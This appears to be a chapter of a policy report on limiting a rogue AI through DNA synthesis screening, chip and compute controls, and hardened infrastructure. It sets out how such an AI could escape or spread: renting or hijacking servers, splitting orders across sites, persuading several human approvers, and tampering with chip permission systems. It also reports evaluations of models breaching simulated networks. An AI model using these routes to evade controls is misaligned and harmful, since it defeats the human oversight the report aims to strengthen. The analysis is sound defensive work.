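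US screening requirements can influence many foreign suppliers because they want American customers. The roadmap mentions a German company that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening requirements. But these pressures don't apply to suppliers that have no American customers and face no national mandate.

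Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to anyone in the United States, however the purchase is funded. It would require a mechanism for detecting orders split among suppliers, which consortium members had lacked in the test. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals, and companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to $750,000. The bill describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader strategy.

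NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Mandatory screening has broad support. *Open Letter* (2026), which the trade publication GEN carried in June, called for it on behalf of life scientists, technologists and former White House officials.

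### AI-redesigned proteins and the software patch

A legal duty to screen helps only if the software can detect dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that little of the original sequence remained. The new versions would probably still fold into a similar shape, so they might still work. Screening software could miss them because it checks for resemblance to known sequences.

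The same study reported that the makers of the screening tools updated them, and that the updated versions were less vulnerable to redesigned proteins. A separate laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether redesigned versions still worked. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as showing that the design tools may not yet be able to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

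Wittmann and colleagues then tested four of the updated tools on fragments. They took 5,505 dangerous sequences, mostly AI redesigns, and 1,036 harmless ones, and divided them on a computer into pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides. A sequence counted as caught if the tool flagged at least one of its pieces. They scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalizes both misses and false alarms:

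MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool caught, TN the number of harmless ones it cleared, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that classified 90 percent of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75 percent of each correctly would score 0.5.

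Two of the four tools performed as well on fragments of about 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences, without changes. The third missed more as fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of these two did better. Even so, scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's protection depends a good deal on which tool it uses.

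The test used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences, so it was easier than it may sound and can't show how often the tools miss a redesign altogether. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA, but that is partly why the tools were repaired. The people who found the weakness were working with the people who could fix it, and the fix was ready by the time they published.

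One update also protects every supplier that installs it, like the repairs in Majumdar and Chavan's model that remove a whole family of weaknesses. The eight companies in the retest show that the outcome is very different when a repair depends on many separate businesses changing their habits. NSTM-6 may narrow this difference, since NIST will test suppliers as well as software.

The patch will not last indefinitely. Wittmann and colleagues expect the current approach to fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. The logical replacement would be software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but none was ready for use in July 2026. By November, Monrad and colleagues were warning that AI agents had become so capable that many screening procedures might need further patches.

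NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without harming their function. A watermark could reassure suppliers about designs from tools that apply it, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't.

### Keeping attackers guessing

The roadmap sets four targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90 percent of suppliers should identify sequences of concern. Legitimate researchers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. And attackers should not be able to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

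This last target, which the roadmap calls strategic ambiguity, answers the objection that one careless supplier undoes the work of all the others. The objection holds if the attacker knows which supplier is careless, just as Powell's attacker could see the defender's whole budget before choosing a target. The roadmap's model for hiding weak points is LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could trace them if stolen. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars carried one.

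A simple calculation shows how much depends on secrecy. Suppose screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders wherever a supplier uses it, and half of the attackers it catches are arrested or give up. The rest try again with another supplier chosen at random. If a share c of suppliers screen, a single order succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9c, and the attacker eventually succeeds with probability (1 − 0.9c)/(1 − 0.45c). These invented inputs give the following results.

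| Suppliers that screen | A single order succeeds | Attacker eventually succeeds, choosing at random | Attacker eventually succeeds, knowing who does not screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

Sentinel Bio's own model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, is more detailed and also lets deterrence and police work vary. In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, but gains come quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent. Both calculations depend heavily on what happens after a company refuses an order. In the simpler model, if nobody reports the attacker and the attacker never gives up, the attacker always succeeds eventually, at any level of coverage.

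Car thieves stayed away partly because they feared arrest, and a rogue AI may not respond the same way. If it works through people it has deceived, they bear much of the risk. It might also be patient enough to learn by trial which suppliers refuse. But an AI that needs to stay hidden has a lot to lose if a supplier reports a strange order to the FBI, since an investigation could expose the whole operation.

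Ambiguity also conflicts with certification. Researchers with federal money have to know which suppliers qualify under NSTM-6, but a public list would show attackers which suppliers to try instead. The roadmap warns against such lists for this reason and favors national mandates, under which an attacker has to assume that any supplier in the country may screen. But mandates in China, the United States and the European Union would cover only about 70 percent of suppliers of gene-length DNA. Reaching 80 percent would take laws or more voluntary screening in other countries.

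### How much of the chokepoint the line covers

Synthetic DNA is closer to a true chokepoint than most things an attacker needs to engineer a pathogen. Few companies make it at gene length, and substitutes are hard to improvise. But screening covers only part of the supply. Even when NSTM-6 is in full force, American suppliers with no federally funded customers will be free to ship orders without screening them, and so will many suppliers abroad. New laws could close these gaps without any new science.

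Laws on DNA sales would not cover live pathogens, which need separate controls. Sentinel Bio is starting a program on live pathogens and on the contract and automated laboratories that could do lab work for an attacker. Gronvall also regards screening as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Like the Great Wall as Clausewitz described it, DNA synthesis screening can be worth having even if it is incomplete. It stops clumsy buyers and pushes more capable ones toward routes that may require more skill or more contact with people who could become suspicious. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, whose work the roadmap cites, estimated that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent.

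A check at 200 companies will also matter less if laboratories become able to print long sequences themselves, or reliably assemble them from very short pieces. According to the roadmap, manufacturers can build screening into benchtop machines far more easily now than they could add it to thousands of machines later. Yet as far as Monrad and colleagues could tell in November 2026, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines. They remain committed to screening, but said they would give it lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

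## Controls on computing power

The argument for treating computing power, or compute, as a chokepoint is that a rogue AI needs it whatever route of attack it chooses. Controls on chips and data centers could therefore, in principle, cover routes that DNA synthesis screening leaves open. But the United States designed the controls now in force mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and how much they would hinder a rogue AI depends on what it would use the chips for.

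### One copy, many copies or a successor

A rogue AI could use computing power to run one copy of itself, run thousands of copies, or train a stronger successor. The usual unit for comparing these needs is the H100, a data center chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends on how much memory it needs. Raschka (2026) ranked Amazon Ergo first among American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a copy needs 14 chips to load and about 16, or two standard servers, to run comfortably. Storing the parameters less precisely could let a copy fit on one server. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so even one could do the work of a small team.

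Ten thousand such copies would need 160,000 H100s. Training is harder to estimate, because leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs. Suppose a stronger successor takes 10^27 arithmetic operations, and an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed. The run then takes

10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 690 million chip-hours

or about 290 days on 100,000 chips. The costs below assume a rental price of $3 an hour for each H100. Real prices vary with supply.

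| Need | Hardware | Rental cost | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 16 H100s | About $1,150 a day | Identity checks, if it rents from a provider that makes them |
| Run 10,000 copies | 160,000 H100s | About $11.5 million a day | Identity checks, and export licenses for large sites abroad |
| Train a stronger successor | 100,000 H100s for 290 days | About $2.1 billion in total | The same as for 10,000 copies |

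A weaker successor would cost far less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (word fragment) of text. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its parameters at a time. Training a model with that many active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, which 1,000 H100s could finish in the same 290 days for about $21 million. Adapting a model someone else has trained costs even less.

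### Licenses, remote access and identity checks

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been expanding its chip controls since October 2022. Companies generally need a license to send advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo. But since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has considered applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

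Much of the later rulemaking has dealt with ways around the original barrier, such as buying through a subsidiary abroad. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without the required licenses. The gap appeared after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. A year later, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that companies with a Chinese parent need licenses wherever they are, but it let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had.

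Another way around was to leave the chips abroad and rent them. BIS (2026) announced in November that it would close this route, through a rule that took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
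- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across one data center or a linked group.
- The requirement also applies when an operator takes on such customers after buying the chips.
- Data centers that already serve these customers on this scale have 90 days to get a license.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses too, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned.

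Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run about 47 copies of Ergo. Because the rule counts unlinked data centers separately, a customer could stay below the threshold at each of several sites, a problem similar to the one DNA suppliers have with split orders. Separate copies can easily run at different sites, but a large training run needs its chips closely connected.

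The rule also gives cloud providers a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The January policy on H200s makes customer checks and safeguards on remote access a condition of the license. These checks might catch a rogue AI that rents servers under a poorly made false identity. But a rogue AI has no headquarters, and if it works through a front company in a country the rule doesn't cover, an ownership check may find nothing wrong. An order for computing power also reveals less about its purpose than an order for DNA, because the same servers can run a shop's chatbot or an escaped AI.

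### The comparison with enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that governments control advanced AI chips much more tightly, treating them like enriched uranium. It argued that compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cited a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. It also argued that officials can count chips because, unlike ideas and data, they are physical objects that come from a few manufacturers.

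The precedent for controlling chips is nuclear material, which governments track through licenses, measured shipments and shared intelligence about suspicious buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to name the recipient of every high-end chip and report each resale or move. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips on site, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody could secretly resell them.

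They would also change the chips' firmware, the low-level code that runs on them. A chip can estimate which country it is in by timing signals from several known points. It could shut down in the wrong country, or stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renewed its permission. It could also block connections to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Some Nvidia chips already have security features that manufacturers could adapt for this.

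The comparison with uranium is weaker in two respects. The minimum amount of material for a bomb depends on physics and stays much the same, whereas better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI. Enriched uranium also cannot be copied, but a model that took 100,000 chips to train can be copied onto 16. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair chip security with protection of the trained models.

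The "rogue actors" in their argument are terrorist groups and small pariah states, which have to get chips from someone else, whereas a rogue AI may already be running on such chips.

### What the controls have done so far

The best evidence on the existing controls comes from China, their main target. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They estimated that chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s were operating there, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest. Under the table's assumptions, the Chinese site would take almost a year to train the stronger successor, while Colossus 2 would take less than four weeks.

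The gap between the United States and China is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, projected that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. The controls may not account for the whole gap, since nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without them.

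Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia hardware, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The AI buildings at Horinger, one of China's largest domestic sites, have a power capacity of 286 megawatts, less than a fifth as much. If the estimate is roughly right, restricted chips have added more to China's compute than Horinger has.

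The barrier still raises costs. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the remote-access rule. The Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, and the rule is too new for anyone to have tested its forecast.

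### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so the gap between these models and the best proprietary ones shows how soon people can get a capability without stealing it or needing permission. Raschka measured this gap by taking each open-weight model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind and still led the open-weight models. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

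Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of about four months, and makes its own estimate of 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete. Both figures probably understate the lag behind the real frontier, because companies may have had stronger models in private before releasing them.

These models also do paid work, so the evidence of their ability is not limited to test scores, which can overstate it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can copy the weights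 indefinitely and train away the built-in safeguards at little cost.

Huawei is projected to produce only one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese model is only three months behind. One reason is that Chinese labs have rented Nvidia chips abroad in addition to using Huawei's. Another is that the lag measures how capable each copy of a model is, while total compute limits how many copies a country can run. Controls could therefore leave China with models nearly as good as America's but far fewer chips to run them on.

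Slower releases in China would widen the lag only up to a point. Suppose Moonshot always comes within 64 days of the frontier when it publishes a model. Just before its next release, it would be about eight months behind if it released models every six months, and about 14 months behind if it released them once a year. But Ergo is American, and chip controls aimed at China don't stop Amazon from publishing it. On the December figures, Ergo alone would keep the lag to about six months. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

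### A threat that starts behind the barrier

Chips pass through a chokepoint when they are made and sold. A rogue AI may first appear on chips that have already passed it, perhaps in the data center of the American company that trained it, where installing them required no export license. In that case, even stopping all chip smuggling would not affect the AI's first copies.

A rogue AI could spread without buying chips, either by renting servers with money it had earned or stolen or by taking over poorly secured machines. At the assumed price, renting servers for one copy costs about $35,000 a month, which many small businesses could afford. A location check on each chip would find nothing wrong, because the chips would be where their owners had installed them.

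Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, a job that takes 1 percent of the world's AI compute today will take only 0.3 percent in a year and will be harder to notice. Better methods also reduce the compute the job needs. If they cut it to a third each year, the job's share would fall to about 0.1 percent in a year, and a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

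A rule with a fixed threshold therefore weakens unless officials keep lowering the threshold. The 760 H100s that the remote-access rule allows at a single site could support three times as much capability after one year of such progress.

### What a limit on growth could achieve

Controls on computing power can still be useful even if they don't prevent the first copy. Going from one copy to 10,000, or to a stronger successor, takes large amounts of equipment, and large sites are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting and measuring the cooling units visible in satellite images. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They could tell from blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower that some of the other buildings were operating.

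But the satellite images cannot show which program is running inside. Even the estimate of capacity is loose, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Satellites could help find an undeclared data center built for a rogue AI, but not a rogue AI using a tenth of a known site, where the operator's records would be more informative.

Limits on compute also work better against tasks that need the chips to be together. A rogue AI could scatter 10,000 copies of itself over thousands of hijacked servers, none of them conspicuous from outside. It would have more trouble scattering a training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results. If a run occupies 100,000 connected chips for 290 days, the owner has a long time to notice the lost capacity and a very large bill. The strongest argument for compute controls is therefore that they could keep a rogue AI from building something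 more capable than itself. This argument is weaker if the AI escapes inside a company that trains such models anyway, because it might be able to tamper with a run the company has approved.

Even a loose limit on the number of copies could help responders. In the earlier example, a reserve of 50 had 2.3 days before a breach of size 10 outgrew it. If the attacker could find only enough compute to reach size 40, that reserve would always be large enough, although damage would still mount until the reserve arrived.

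Of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose, renewable permission and limits on networking would do the most to enforce such a ceiling. Both would still apply to chips that are in their proper place, and permission could lapse for the chips a rogue AI was using without anyone cutting power to a whole data center. The system that grants permission would need strong protection, because an AI that controlled it could keep its own chips running and disable the defenders' chips.

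Rapid growth in the world's compute makes it urgent to add these features, but it also means they could spread quickly. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips not yet installed will provide about 70 percent of it a year from now. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports slower growth in sales, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, the share would still be 60 percent. The older chips would still be more than enough for a rogue AI's first copies, but a growing share of the large clusters it would need to expand would have the controls.

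## Hardened infrastructure

Hardening a system means making it more difficult to break into, or making a break-in less harmful. This limits the damage each copy of a rogue AI can do, while chip controls could limit how many copies of itself the AI runs. Power companies, waterworks and hospitals already do some hardening, mostly to guard against criminals and hostile states.

### From software repairs to hand-operated valves

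Suppose an intruder takes over a billing clerk's computer at a hospital. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the access their work requires, so the clerk's account cannot change a patient's drug dose. If the hospital also separates its networks, the clerk's computer cannot reach the infusion pumps. If the intruder scrambles the records anyway, the hospital can restore them from an offline backup, and staff who have practiced with paper charts can treat patients in the meantime.

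A waterworks can also build safety into its machinery, for example by using a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a harmful amount of chlorine, whatever commands it receives.

| Measure | What it does | How an attack could still succeed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software flaw | Closes one way in | Another flaw or a stolen password | Fixed line |
| Separated networks | Keeps an intruder in the office away from the machinery | Someone carries an infected device across | Fixed line |
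| Formal verification | Rules out whole kinds of flaw in one program | A weakness in a part that the proof leaves out | Fixed line that covers many flaws |
| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen account can do | Theft of an administrator's account | Mostly route-independent |
| Offline backups | Restore data after an attack | Corruption of the data before copying | Route-independent |
| Manual operation | Keeps a service running without computers | Physical damage to the machinery | Route-independent |

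"Route-independent" here refers only to routes through computers.

### Repairs that wait for installation

AI has sharply increased the number of flaws that developers find and fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports figures from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and browsers.

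A repair protects a system only once its operator installs it. If repairs arrive at a steady rate, the number waiting for installation equals that rate multiplied by the average delay. At 1,000 repairs a month, an operator who installs each one 30 days after its release always has about 1,000 known flaws open. A delay of three days leaves about 100 open, and a delay of 12 hours about 17. Most machines use only part of the kernel, and many flaws are useless to attackers, so the exposure is smaller than these counts, but it still shrinks in proportion to the delay.

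Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The NCSC judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems. By December 2026 the agency wanted organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Much industrial equipment cannot keep to that schedule. The controller that opens a valve or a circuit breaker may stay in service for decades, long after its maker has stopped updating the software. Even if a fix exists, installing it may mean stopping the plant and retesting the safety systems. Operators therefore protect the equipment with barriers, such as a separate network or a one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in. The equipment behind a barrier is still vulnerable, so an attacker who finds a way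 around the barrier can exploit all of it.

AI systems have started to get through such defenses in simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an exercise called Cooling Tower around an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* attributes many of the weaknesses in British organizations to years of "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

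### Proving that code has no flaws of a given kind

Formal verification replaces the search for flaws with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. For example, a specification might require that the program never pass a command from the office network to a pump. An engineer or an AI writes the proof, which must cover every possible input, and a separate program checks each step.

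Testing cannot offer the same assurance. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to finish.

The obstacle to verifying software has been the amount of work it takes. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. At that ratio, a program of a million lines would need 23 million lines of proof. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should greatly reduce the work.

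A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and people still have to get the specification right. The proof also usually assumes that the hardware works as described. Even a verified program will accept commands from an intruder who has a valid password. Verification may therefore be most useful for small programs on which a lot depends, such as the gateway in front of old controllers that nobody can repair.

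### How ordinary good practice has performed

So far, the evidence from real attacks favors basic precautions. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency's reasoning, reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), was that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They were looking for familiar kinds of weakness, but faster and more thoroughly than people do. In minutes, AI could find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

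Many organizations have not taken these precautions. Horne said his agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In his view, far too many significant incidents still happen because basic security measures are missing. NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with Cyber Essentials, a British set of basic controls, were 92 percent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Part of that difference may be because careful businesses are more likely to adopt the scheme.

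The November finding describes attackers with fairly crude tools, whose attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. Attacks that good practice would not have stopped may also have gone unnoticed, which would make good practice look more effective than it is.

A test that AISI published a week later is more worrying. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network kept office, management and research systems apart, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and reserved a special workstation for administrators. The models tested had network access but no account, and had to gain control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6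 Sol never did. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, left out some recent patches and turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. For the comparison with fortifications, the most important omission was a security team. Each computer had automated protection, but no human or AI responded to the attack. Clausewitz's objection to undefended ramparts applies here, and a competent team might have had enough time to intervene in those 15 hours.

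Real products have proved harder for these models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on actual software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the challenges the company rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 percent of the hard ones. The ratings are only a rough guide, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. OpenAI said that early results could not rule out its "Critical" level for Astra, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

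### Limits that intelligence cannot overcome

If attackers keep improving this quickly, a defense that relies on their lack of skill will not last. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organization, propose that defenders rely on limits that would constrain even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. For example, some calculations take too long for any computer, a message cannot reveal information it doesn't contain, and moving objects takes time and energy. The researchers present their proposal as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

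In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan first looks for stored keys, so the defenders move the keys offline. As they assume AIvan is more capable, they add shielding against stray radio signals and encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They use a one-time pad as a last resort against an AI that might discover new physics.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Suppose the message is the single bit 1 and the key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Adding them, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an eavesdropper who sees the result learns nothing about the message, however much computing power they have. The same holds for a message of any length if only the sender and recipient have the key and they never reuse it. But the sender has to get the key to the recipient safely beforehand,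 which makes the method impractical for most everyday traffic.

Physical limits can be just as firm, though they protect large secrets better than small ones. A standard formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry, in bits per second:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If shielding reduces a leak to B = 1,000 and S/N = 1/1,000, it carries at most 1.4 bits a second. At that rate, sending out the 1,100 gigabytes of Amazon Ergo would take almost 200,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take three minutes.

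The defender also has to find every channel. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, argues that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that defenders can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and invites readers to challenge it.

### Persuading several people in turn

An AI that cannot break the cryptography might try to persuade someone who has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater see some advantage in this for defenders, because persuasion can fail and risks exposing the attacker. They suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a sensitive action.

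Suppose three people have to agree, and an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each. If their decisions are independent, it persuades all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If it gives up on a group at the first refusal, and half of those who refuse report the approach, about half of all attempts end in a report. An AI that keeps trying new groups of three then has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding before the first report.

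Shared causes make this multiplication invalid. Suppose half of each person's 10 percent chance comes from something that would convince everyone at once, such as a forged order from their common superior.

| People who must agree | Chance that all agree, independent decisions | Chance that all agree, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

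With the shared cause, adding people beyond the second achieves almost nothing. Choosing people from different organizations, who check orders through separate channels, would do more.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater also mention shared-secret schemes, which split a key among several people. In one version, any three of five people can rebuild the key, but two learn nothing about it. The two spare parts protect against loss, but they also let an attacker choose whom to approach. If each person has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent, more than eight times the 0.1 percent chance that three specific people all give in.

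All of this assumes that an AI usually fails to persuade. If it had a 90 percent chance of persuading each person, it would persuade all three of a group of independent people almost three times in four. More than a decade ago Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, played an AI in a series of experiments and often talked the human gatekeeper into releasing it. But each gatekeeper faced him alone, so the experiments did not test the arrangement that RAND's researchers recommend.

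### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Critics reply that humans have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. Good encryption does not help if someone tricks an employee into giving up the key. Critics also object that assessing and upgrading systems takes years, while AI might become far more capable within months. The world also has many systems to protect, including power plants, weapons stores and water supplies.

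Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer of safeguards uses up an attacker's time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, which gives people a chance to respond. They do not promise that any safeguard will hold forever. Their argument reasonably answers the Stuxnet example, since a barrier that only a major covert operation can cross still stops most attackers. It works less well against the complaint about slow upgrades, because a safeguard that nobody has installed yet does not hinder the attacker. The benefit also depends on someone using the time gained, which Zero Energy lacked.

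### Encryption in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians have proved that the one-time pad is secure. Nearly all everyday encryption instead relies on the belief that certain problems are too hard to solve, and AI is now testing that belief.

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. The work of finding them grows steeply with the length of that number, so operators can choose longer keys as computers improve.

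A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, so governments are moving to replacements such as ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of keys, and ML-DSA, which protects digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure, and both standards also use lattices with extra structure.

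A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The work the attack requires grows much more slowly with n, the size of the lattice's components, than experts had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel considered this, together with Anthropic's other results, meaningful evidence for their security.

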